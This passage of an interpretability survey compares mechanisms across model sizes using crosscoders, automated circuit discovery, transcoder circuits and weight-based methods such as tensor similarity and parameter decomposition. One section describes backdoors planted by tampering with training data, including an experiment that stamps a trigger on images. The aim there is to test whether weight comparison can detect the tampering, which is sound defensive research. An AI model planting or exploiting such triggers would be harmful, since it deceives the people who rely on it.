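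Groups of unstable features can still span the same subspace of the activity. Suppose the activity for some topic varies within a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but the best cosine similarity between a feature from one SAE and a feature from the other is only 0.71. Comparing the planes avoids the false difference that matching features one at a time would show.

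A crosscoder avoids some of this trouble because both models use the same dictionary, but its results also depend on the seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their Llama–Qwen crosscoder with three seeds. The broad feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs, and the feature for American superiority appeared in two. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

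Dictionary size matters for a similar reason. When Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 1% or 3% of the dictionary for exclusive features instead of 5%, they still found the broad Chinese Communist Party feature but missed some narrower ones on topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. If a large model represents more concepts than a small one, a dictionary of fixed size covers a smaller share of the large model's concepts, so a comparison between the two may miss some differences. Repeating the comparison with a larger dictionary would show whether new exclusive features keep appearing.

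A developer could measure how often a crosscoder reports false differences by training it on a small model and a HyperCloned copy, where every feature exclusive to one model must be false. Training a second crosscoder on two small models with different seeds would show how many exclusive features to expect when the models are the same size.

### Shared features and shared steps

Networks A and B, which solve XOR by different steps, show how much a dictionary can reveal about mechanism. A crosscoder can rebuild both hidden layers exactly with three features:

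| Feature fires on | Direction in A | Direction in B | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Shared |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Shared |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | Exclusive to B |

The crosscoder detects a real difference that the stitch between A and B missed. But the same exclusive feature would appear if someone had only inserted B's units into A in canceling pairs, which wouldn't change A's mechanism.

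Deleting the exclusive feature leaves the output unchanged in both the padded version of A and B, so it doesn't tell them apart. In the padded version of A, the added units cancel. In B, the deletion gives (1, 1) the same hidden values as (0, 0), and the answer to both is 0. Yet B depends on its second unit, because deleting that unit alone changes the answer to (1, 1) from 0 to 2. Deleting the feature doesn't reveal this because the dictionary has combined the second unit with the first into a single feature whose effects on the output cancel.

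Two models can also share all their features but use them in different steps. In the indirect-object example, one model passes on the position of the repeated name and the other passes on the name itself. Both models could represent the name and its position, and a crosscoder would then class both features as shared. The models would still differ in which feature their later layers read. Tracing those connections takes other tools, such as the transcoders used to map circuits.

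One partial solution is to measure what each feature does in each model. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on checkpoints of three language models with about a billion parameters each. For every feature, they estimated how much deleting it would weaken or strengthen the model's preference for the correct verb form, as in choosing between "is" and "are". They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

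share for checkpoint c = |effect in c| / (sum of |effect| over all checkpoints)

In Pythia 1B, a feature for the word "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, so it mattered at the first and last checkpoints but had almost no effect at the second. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at the same checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the models gradually replace features for particular word fragments with more general ones.

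Yu and colleagues also show that a model can change how it uses its features without acquiring new ones. They studied *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns from the scores that a stronger "teacher" gives to the student's own text. A crosscoder produces one list of feature strengths for all models, so it doesn't show which model made a feature fire. They therefore put the activity of one student version into both of the crosscoder's student inputs and left the teacher's input unchanged.

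Distillation gave the student no new features, and more than 98% of its frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%. But with one teacher, a feature for the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning, fired 35% less often. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues gave some students preliminary training on the teacher's text, which made distillation more effective. When they imposed the changes in feature strength caused by this training on a student without it, that student's accuracy came close to that of the students that had the training. Applying the same changes to randomly chosen features did not have this effect. How a model uses its shared features can therefore affect its performance, and comparing decoder lengths would not reveal this.

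A large model may divide among several features a role that a single feature plays in a small model. This redundancy can distort measurements of a feature's effects, as it does with attention heads. Deleting the whole group from the large model and the single feature from the small one, then comparing the results, would help show whether the role has changed or only spread out.

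## Comparing circuits between model sizes

Circuits show how a model's parts connect, which a crosscoder doesn't. Researchers traced the first circuits largely by hand, including the 26-head circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. Programs can now find circuits, which makes it practical to compare them across many models.

### How a program finds a circuit

The program treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and the plain layers between them, known as MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An edge connects two nodes if the later one can read what the earlier one adds to the residual stream. The search then has five steps:

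1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer or lacks the information needed for the right one.
2. Measure how much the output changes when one edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Discard the edges that matter least.
4. Run the original prompts with corrupted values on every edge outside the circuit. If the answers stay right, the circuit is sufficient.
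5. Corrupt only the edges inside the circuit. If the right answers disappear, the circuit is also necessary.

A method called ACDC tests edges one at a time. It removes edge e from the current circuit C if

KL(full model's output ‖ output of C without e) < τ

A higher threshold τ gives a smaller but less accurate circuit. A faster method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger Pythia models' accuracy on a copying task, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

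Pruning edges one at a time gives arbitrary results when a model has backup heads. The program drops whichever of two interchangeable heads it tests first and then has to keep the other, so two searches of one model can return different circuits for the same mechanism.

### Components, roles and algorithms

Researchers can compare two circuits at three levels:

- **Components.** Do the circuits contain the same heads and edges? The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. It works within one model, but not between models of different sizes, whose heads have no common numbering.
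- **Roles.** Do the circuits contain the same kinds of head, such as name movers?
- **Algorithm.** Do the roles pass the same information to one another in the same order?

A rescaled mechanism can use different components, but they play the same roles in the same algorithm. Finding the same roles in two models does not show that they use the same algorithm, because the same kind of attention head may pass on a name's position in one model and the name itself in the other.

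### One algorithm across the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, made the first broad comparison across sizes. They used four tasks:

- identifying the indirect object;
- choosing a pronoun that fits a name;
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year;
- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

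"LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale" studies circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many training checkpoints. Each circuit was the smallest one EAP-IG found that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

Heads with the same role appeared after similar amounts of training in most model sizes. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. *Induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, appeared after about 2 billion.

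Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm itself only on the indirect-object task. They first worked out its steps in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, and these broadly match the three steps in GPT-2 small. Induction heads detect the repeated name, and in models of other sizes duplicate-token heads help detect it. In the last step, copy-suppression heads help the name-mover heads by lowering the repeated name's score.

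They then measured how much each step depends on the heads in the expected role:

importance = effect of ablating those heads / effect of ablating every component that could influence the same step

To *ablate* a part is to remove it or replace its output. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads in the last step. The scores didn't change abruptly during training. The smallest model never learned the task.

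Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia 160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which turns "11" into "12", faded late in training as a head in another layer took over. Comparing individual heads would have suggested a new mechanism each time, even though other heads had taken over the same roles.

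This is good evidence for a shared algorithm, but the models could still differ. A score of 50% means that half of the measured effect comes from components outside the expected role. The scores also cover only steps found in the 160-million-parameter model, so a larger model could have an additional route and still score well. Tigges and colleagues studied one family of models and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

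The same type of head can even play different roles in different model families. Copy-suppression heads lower performance at identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small but raise it in Pythia, which is consistent with the low congruity between the two families.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) studies filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "what" fills a gap later in the sentence ("I know what the boy ate"). Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B have the same number of layers and heads and differ only in width, and their results were distributed similarly across the network. Models with more layers processed sentences with these dependencies in earlier layers, but each model used one localized mechanism for the different constructions.

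### Whether circuits grow with size

Tigges and colleagues found that larger models tend to have circuits with more nodes. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.9 for the year task, 0.72 for indirect objects and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. But with six model sizes, only the correlation for the year task is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation above about 0.81. Because there was only one model per size, differences between random seeds could also explain part of the trend.

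Parameter count may also be the wrong measure of size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits for copying had about 1,410 edges in Pythia 160M but about 910 in Pythia 1B. The larger model is wider but has fewer heads, so its graph has fewer edges that a circuit could include.

The search method can also make circuits appear to grow with model size. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a method that traces what makes each attention head attend where it does. On indirect objects, the older version found an average of 123 nodes in Pythia 160M and 688 in Gemma-2 2B, a more than fivefold difference. The refined version, which drops irrelevant parts, found 76 and 87, a difference of 14%. For pronouns, the refined circuit was smaller in Gemma-2 2B (8 nodes) than in Pythia 160M (33).

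Counting heads across different designs is even less reliable. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed heads in order of importance until performance on a copying task fell by 80%. This took 22 heads in Pythia 1.4B and 28 in Pythia 6.9B, but only two to six in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 uses *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each set serves six heads, so one removal can disable all six. Venkatesh considers this design the most likely explanation, but notes that the two families also differ in training data and methods.

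Venkatesh also describes an abrupt change with size. Removing all attention heads in the first layer cut accuracy on factual questions by 36% in Qwen2.5 0.5B, but by 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. This could be a changed mechanism, but every later layer depends on the first, so removing its heads may disrupt information that many tasks need. In both larger models, the most important head for identifying indirect objects was also in the first layer, which fits this simpler explanation.

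### A shift in how models learn from examples

*In-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, is a stronger counterexample to the idea that the mechanism stays the same as models grow. For example, given several pairs of opposites followed by "fast", a model should answer "slow". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads account for most of this ability. The paper's evidence was strongest for small attention-only models, and it acknowledged that the claim is harder to establish for larger ones.

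*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output represents the task itself. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts for that task, and scored the head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

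Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by one score included none of the top 2% by the other, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. Because the two scores are correlated, they ablated the strongest heads by each score while sparing the top heads by the other.

In the smallest model, ablating induction heads and ablating function-vector heads had similar effects on accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads reduced it much more. Someone who studied only the smallest model could easily overestimate how much induction heads matter in the larger ones.

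The shift in importance looks real, but whether the mechanism has changed depends on the level of description. Most of the models contain both kinds of head, but how much each kind contributes varies. The comparison is also not quite even across sizes, because sparing the top 2% of heads means sparing about one head in the smallest model and about 20 in the largest Pythia model tested.

The result also depends on which behavior the researchers measure. The 2022 paper measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. "Learning from context" covers at least two behaviors, so a comparison between models has to measure the same one in each.

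Training can also shift the balance. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some layers repeatedly. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples, but the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did. If a developer builds a larger model by adding layers to a smaller one, the method of growth, rather than the final size, may have changed the balance.

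The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also changes within a single training run. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged after about 1,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many heads started as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, but none did the reverse. These heads changed roles, whereas in Pythia 160M other heads replaced the name movers.

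### Different circuits for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* presents the best-documented case of circuits that look different but do the same thing. The model reads A B C D, some unrelated words and A B C again, and should copy D to complete the repeated sequence. The rule is the same for rare and common words, so the researchers varied only how often the words occurred in Pythia's training text.

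Running ACDC on five Pythia models gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits, one for each combination of model, prompt condition and prompt set. The five conditions were four frequency bands and a mixed control, each with three sets of prompts. Removing any circuit's edges from its model reduced the model's accuracy to at most 0.44%, so every circuit contained something necessary for the task.

The circuits differed by band. In every model, two circuits from the same band had more edges in common than two circuits from different bands, by a small but statistically reliable margin. The larger models also seemed more specialized:

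| Pythia model | Share of edges kept | Share of circuit found in all five conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 74% | 81% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 51% | 93% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 36% | 96% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 39% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 27% | 97% |

From the middle columns alone, one could conclude that larger models develop separate mechanisms for rare and common words. *Transfer efficiency* tests this conclusion. The researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy:

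transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band where the edges came from

In Pythia 1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The efficiency would be far below 100% if the edges performed a computation specific to their band, so they helped with copying in general.

Other tests support this. In every model above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. When the researchers swapped internal activity between prompts from different bands in these models, the answer followed the swapped activity at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as for swaps within a band.

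Much of the difference between circuits came from the search. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three searches on the same band. Yet a circuit from one search was as accurate on another search's prompts as on its own. The backup problem explains how this can happen. When several routes work, small differences between prompts determine which one stays in the circuit.

In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits found on common words scored 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits having more edges. When they repeated the main comparisons on verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, but the direction of the difference reversed in four of the five models.

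### Scoring circuits too generously

The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. *Edge-level* scoring keeps only the edges the search selected. *Source-level* scoring keeps every edge leaving a component that has at least one selected edge, so it restores many routes the search removed.

In Pythia 1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions had about 12% accuracy under edge-level scoring and about 97% under source-level scoring, an inflation of 85 points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. Source-level scores can therefore make a partial circuit for a large model look nearly complete. Many circuit researchers, including Tigges and colleagues, work with whole heads and have not checked how much this matters.

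### Testing whether the method can detect a real difference

A method that never detected a functional difference between conditions would also have produced these results. To rule this out, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from earlier in the text or ignore the text and answer from a memorized table.

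Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, direct ablations showed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers and the memorized answers on the MLPs there. The researchers then ran the same circuit search on the six models:

| | Same rule, different searches | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of one circuit on the other's prompts | 99.9% | 57.7% |

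Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −6%. The method can therefore detect a difference when two mechanisms use clearly separate parts. The experiment doesn't show that it can distinguish mechanisms that overlap, as they may in a pretrained language model. The search also makes one decision per edge for all positions in the text, so it could miss a difference between mechanisms that use the same edges at different positions.

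The transfer test can't directly compare models of different sizes, because an edge in a small model has no counterpart in a large one. But a developer could run the test separately in each model. If the circuits for two kinds of prompt are interchangeable in the small model but not in the large one, the large model has probably developed a separate mechanism for one kind of prompt.

### Prompts that call for different mechanisms

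*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as indirect-object sentences with two people and with three, and finds that many circuits fail on the other variant. All three models tested had indirect-object pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant, but none had such pairs for arithmetic.

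Edge overlap poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and Gemma-2 2B. When a head attends from one word to another, their method looks for *signals*, small parts of earlier components' outputs whose removal would stop the head from attending there.

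The circuits formed distinct clusters by prompt format. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended mainly on the order of the names, while in Pythia 160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. Heads received different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. When they translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to a language, so comparing only the components would miss differences in the signals.

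If a study uses one sentence format for a small model and another for a large one, an effect of format could look like an effect of size. Using a single format for both is not enough, because the models may agree on that format and differ on others. It is safer to test several formats in both models and compare the whole pattern of results.

### Circuits made of features

A head or an MLP can do several unrelated things, so a circuit made of whole components may not show which information passes along an edge. *Transcoders* give a finer description. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads an MLP's input h and predicts the MLP's output instead of rebuilding what it read:

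- feature strengths = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)
- predicted output = W_dec · feature strengths + b_dec

The function f keeps most strengths at zero, and training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b.

To trace a circuit for one prompt, researchers replace every MLP with its transcoder and add back the transcoder's error, so the model's output stays the same. They also freeze the attention patterns and the residual stream's normalization factors at their values for that prompt. The direct effects between features then involve only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so researchers can calculate them exactly. The resulting circuit shows what the features contribute given where the heads attended, but not why the heads attended there.

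### Planning a noun before choosing its article

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoder circuits to look for a mechanism that develops with model size. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to factor in the noun before it writes the article.

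Hanna and Ameisen say a model does *latent planning* if its internal representation of a noun causes it both to produce that noun later and to choose earlier words that fit the noun. Being able to read the noun from the model's activity is not enough.

All five models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did equally well on "an". The two smallest always chose "a", and accuracy on "an" rose gradually with size among the models in between. Overall accuracy would partly hide this difference. Of the 458 descriptions in the dataset, 353 call for "a", so a model that always chooses "a" would score 77%.

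In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". To test whether the models depend on the noun features, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero where a model had answered correctly, and multiplied them by five where it had failed:

| Intervention | Cases that need "an" | Cases that need "a" |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the noun features | Right article becomes less likely | Almost no effect |
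| Boosting the noun features | Right article becomes much more likely | Almost no effect |

Boosting randomly chosen features did not help, so the improvement was not a side effect of stronger activity in general. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed. This shows that the noun features work largely through intermediate features, such as those for "say an", rather than by raising the score of "an" directly.

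Whether the mechanism changes with size depends on which models are compared. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models have the same kind of noun features as the 14-billion-parameter model, and boosting those features also improves their answers. Far fewer noun features are active when these two models fail than when they succeed, so they may differ from the 14-billion-parameter model in how reliably they activate the features. The two smallest models rarely activate any noun features and choose "a" regardless of the noun. The largest model has a step that they lack, so the mechanism does change between them.

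The smaller models fail even though they can work out the answer. In a similar task, the prompt says that there were five dogs and four went away, and the model has to continue "Now there" with "is", because one dog remains. The small models write "are" but then correctly give the number as one, so they don't use the answer in time to choose the verb.

Performance also depended on instruction training and the task. Versions of the models without instruction training were slightly better at choosing "an" from 1.7 billion parameters up, but worse at choosing "is". In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model chose the less frequent article "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found few noun features to intervene on. They conclude that models learn to plan separately for different tasks.

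The models also showed little planning over longer distances. When they completed rhyming couplets, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did.

The "a" cases show that comparing models only on prompts where they behave alike can miss a new mechanism. In these cases, the smallest and largest models usually give the same answer, and removing the largest model's noun features makes almost no difference. A researcher could correctly conclude that neither model depends on planning for these prompts but wrongly assume the same about other prompts.

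Researchers sometimes keep only the questions that every model answers correctly, so that differences in ability don't distort the comparison. Venkatesh did this in one test of factual recall. That rule would remove every "an" case here, because the two smallest models never choose "an". To find the new mechanism, a developer has to include prompts on which the smaller model's default answer is wrong.

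## Comparing weights without choosing test inputs

A developer has to guess where two models might differ before including such prompts, and some differences are almost impossible to guess. A *backdoor*, for example, is a rule that someone plants by tampering with the training data, and it acts only when an input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model's answers, activity and circuits can all look unchanged. But the weights determine what a model does on every input, so comparing them could remove the need to guess.

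### Why raw weights mislead

The simplest comparison is to list each network's weights and take the cosine between the two lists. For XOR network A and a copy with its two units swapped, the cosine is −0.33, although the swap doesn't change what the network computes or how. Averaging the two networks' weights is worse, because the incoming weights cancel and the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

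Transformers allow more changes of this kind. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, list four: reordering units, reordering or splitting attention heads, rotating the residual stream, and changing coordinates inside a head. They undo these changes as far as possible, then move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's. The *loss barrier* is the largest rise in loss along the way:

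barrier = max over λ of [ loss(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − λ · loss(θ₁) − (1 − λ) · loss(θ₂) ]

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, and λ runs from 0 to 1. Theus and colleagues compared models that differed only in their random seed:

| Alignment before averaging | Image transformers (CIFAR-10 photographs) | Small GPT-2-style models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Learned, but only reordering the residual stream | 0.45 | 1.58 |
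| Learned, including rotations | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) argued in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that two models use different mechanisms if a barrier remains between them after alignment. By "mechanism" they mean the properties of an input that a model relies on, such as an object's shape or its background, not the steps it carries out. In their experiments, a barrier remained after reordering between image classifiers that relied on a planted visual cue and classifiers trained without the cue. But in the GPT-2-style models, allowing rotations removed most of the barrier left after reordering. A remaining barrier may therefore only mean that the alignment was incomplete.

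The method can handle different widths. Theus and colleagues aligned image transformers of width 256 and 512, though the loss rose noticeably near the smaller model. The method still needs test inputs, because the best alignments are learned from data and the barrier is measured as loss on chosen examples.

### A network as a polynomial

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid both alignment and data, but only for networks that multiply values together where ordinary networks use ReLU or a similar function. The basic part is a *bilinear layer*. Each of its units computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

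output = Σₕ oₕ · (lₕ · x)(rₕ · x)

Here lₕ and rₕ are the two lists of incoming weights of unit h, and oₕ is its outgoing weight. The input x includes a constant 1 so that a unit can add a fixed amount. Multiplying out the brackets turns the layer into a polynomial, and two polynomials are the same function exactly when their coefficients match.

Three bilinear layers that solve XOR show how the comparison works:

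- Layer C: (x₁ − x₂) · (x₁ − x₂)
- Layer D: x₁ · x₁ + x₂ · x₂ − 2 · x₁ · x₂
- Layer E: (x₁ + x₂) · (2 − x₁ − x₂)

Networks C and E each have one unit. C measures how far apart the inputs are, like network A, and E uses the count of ones, like network B. D has three units and computes the same function as C.

The weights of each layer give a table of coefficients, with a row for each input in the left-hand sum and a column for each input in the right-hand sum. Leaving out the constant, which neither layer uses, C's table has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). D's has rows (1, −2) and (0, 1), because D multiplies x₁ on the left by x₂ on the right but never the reverse. The cosine between these tables is 0.82, which falsely suggests a difference. Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, only the sum of the two off-diagonal entries affects the output. *Symmetrization* replaces each entry with the average of itself and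 its mirror image:

Sⱼₖ = ½ · Σₕ oₕ · (lₕⱼ rₕₖ + rₕⱼ lₕₖ)

D's −2 and 0 both become −1, its table now equals C's, and the cosine is 1. *Tensor similarity* is this cosine, taken over the coefficients for all outputs. (A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions.)

The cosine between C and E is 0. Like A and B, they agree on the four test inputs but differ at (½, ½). Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also define a version that equals the cosine between two networks' outputs, averaged over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. They calculate this version from the weights, without drawing any inputs. It is −0.26 for C and E.

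### The same function by different steps

A network's *global function* is its output for every possible input. With full symmetrization, tensor similarity is 1 if and only if two networks have the same global function up to a positive factor. A score below 1 therefore means that multiplying one network's outputs by a positive factor cannot make them match the other's on every input, even if no test so far has found a mismatch.

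A score of 1 does not prove that the steps are the same. C subtracts and then squares, while D squares both inputs and subtracts twice their product. Whether this counts as a changed mechanism depends on the level of description, but the score is 1 either way. The same problem arose with the modular-addition networks, since a layer of simple neurons can produce Clock's logits without following Clock's steps. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that their metric verifies whether two networks "execute identical internal logic", but that claim is too strong for the guarantee they give.

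The guarantee is also weaker for deep networks. Each added bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so the full table soon becomes too large to write down. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead use a method from *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) to work through the layers one at a time, and they symmetrize each layer separately. This can miss a match between networks that compute the same function in different steps. For example, one network might multiply x₁ by x₂ and then square the product, while another squares both inputs and then multiplies the squares. Both compute x₁²x₂², but their layer-by-layer score is 0. A low score between deep networks may therefore come from different steps, a different function or both.

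### Four tests

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the score by comparing checkpoints saved while training small networks. In the first test, a network with one bilinear layer learned to read digits from photographs of house numbers. It started with the digits 0 to 4, and the researchers added the others one by one. They then trained it further on all ten digits as a control, removed the 9s from the training data so that it forgot them, and put them back.

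Tensor similarity separated the checkpoints trained with 9s from those trained without. The split was clearest in the coefficients for the output "9", where the network that had forgotten 9 grouped with the networks that had never learned it. CKA and the cosine of the raw weights showed the split much less clearly. The control checkpoints stayed grouped with the others trained on 9s, so further training alone did not cause the split.

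For modular addition, the researchers trained one bilinear layer with a modulus of 113. The network soon memorized its training pairs, and its accuracy on held-out pairs later jumped from chance to perfect. Tensor similarity showed that the network kept changing after that jump, which accuracy could not have revealed because it was already perfect. The frequencies the network used also kept changing and settled only near the end of training. But tensor similarity doesn't show whether the procedure changed too, because a network can switch to different frequencies and still add numbers the same way.

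The planted-trigger test is the most relevant to a developer. The researchers stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the house-number training images and labeled all of those images "9". The network learned to answer "9" for 96% of stamped images, and it still read 81% of clean test images correctly. To measure how clearly each method separated the checkpoints from before and after the tampering, the researchers subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within them:

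| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine of raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on stamped images works best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images. It works only modestly better than comparing raw weights here because the checkpoints come from one training run, during which the units are unlikely to change order. Comparing raw weights would work much worse between separately trained networks. The figure of 0.43 is slightly optimistic, since a developer wouldn't know to look at "9" and would have to check all ten outputs.

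The last test used a language model with two layers of attention and 2.9 million parameters, trained on The Pile, a large public collection of text. Across 101 checkpoints, similarity of outputs, activity and raw weights separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity divided training into several periods. The researchers didn't identify what changed between these periods, and because the model has two layers, the score may partly reflect a change of steps.

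The score may include differences that don't affect outputs in practice. In a separate experiment, small networks had to find the second-largest of four numbers. For eight of nine kinds of input, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' outputs. For the ninth, the last number was always −10, and the correlation fell to 0.61 because the networks never had to choose that number and many weights had no effect on the answer. Real text is also a tiny part of what a language model could receive as input, so two models could get a low score because they differ on inputs that no user will ever type.

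### Which networks the method can compare

Networks of different hidden width can be compared in principle, because the size of the coefficient table depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. This is why C, with one unit, and D, with three, could score 1. But Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared only networks of the same size with each other, so nobody has shown how the score behaves between a small trained network and a large one. The layer-by-layer calculation also requires equal depth, because it pairs each layer of one network with the same layer of the other. Most pairs of Pythia sizes differ in depth, so they could not be compared this way even if someone rebuilt them with bilinear layers.

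The method does not work on ordinary transformers, because softmax, the function that turns attention scores into attention weights, is not a polynomial, and neither are the usual activation functions in MLPs. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a whole ordinary transformer can be written as a single tensor, but that tensor changes with the input. A comparison would again depend on which inputs were chosen.

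A developer would have to train a different kind of model from the start, but it may perform almost as well. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained language models with about 500 million parameters and found that the bilinear version needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Allowing for flaws in the comparison, Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. Smaller bilinear models did much worse relative to ordinary ones, and the experiments are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

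### Splitting the weights into steps

*Parameter decomposition* looks for the mechanisms themselves and works on ordinary transformers. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), training encodes mechanisms in the weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for them. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed a version that recovered known mechanisms in toy networks better than an earlier method.

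Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts plus a remainder:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each part responds to one direction in its input, v_c, and writes one direction to its output, u_c. A helper network estimates how necessary each part is at each position in a text. Training then weakens the parts that the helper network marks as unnecessary, in combinations chosen to change the model's output as much as possible, and penalizes any change. It also rewards using few parts at a time.

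This should prevent one kind of false difference between networks. If someone adds two identical units that cancel each other out, the decomposition can treat their incoming weights as one part. Weakening that part changes both units equally, so they still cancel, and the method can mark the part as unneeded.

The decomposition of the language model had about 10,000 parts in use, with an average of 205 needed at any position. Many parts in the attention layers spanned several heads, which is another reason not to compare models head by head. Editing a single part changed which emoticons the model predicted, so at least some parts do what their descriptions suggest.

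The decomposition still doesn't fully account for the model's behavior. With only the needed parts switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about where it had been after a tenth of its training. A longer search also found combinations of "unneeded" parts that completely broke the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but a part that matters in some combinations is hard to dismiss when judging whether a mechanism has changed.

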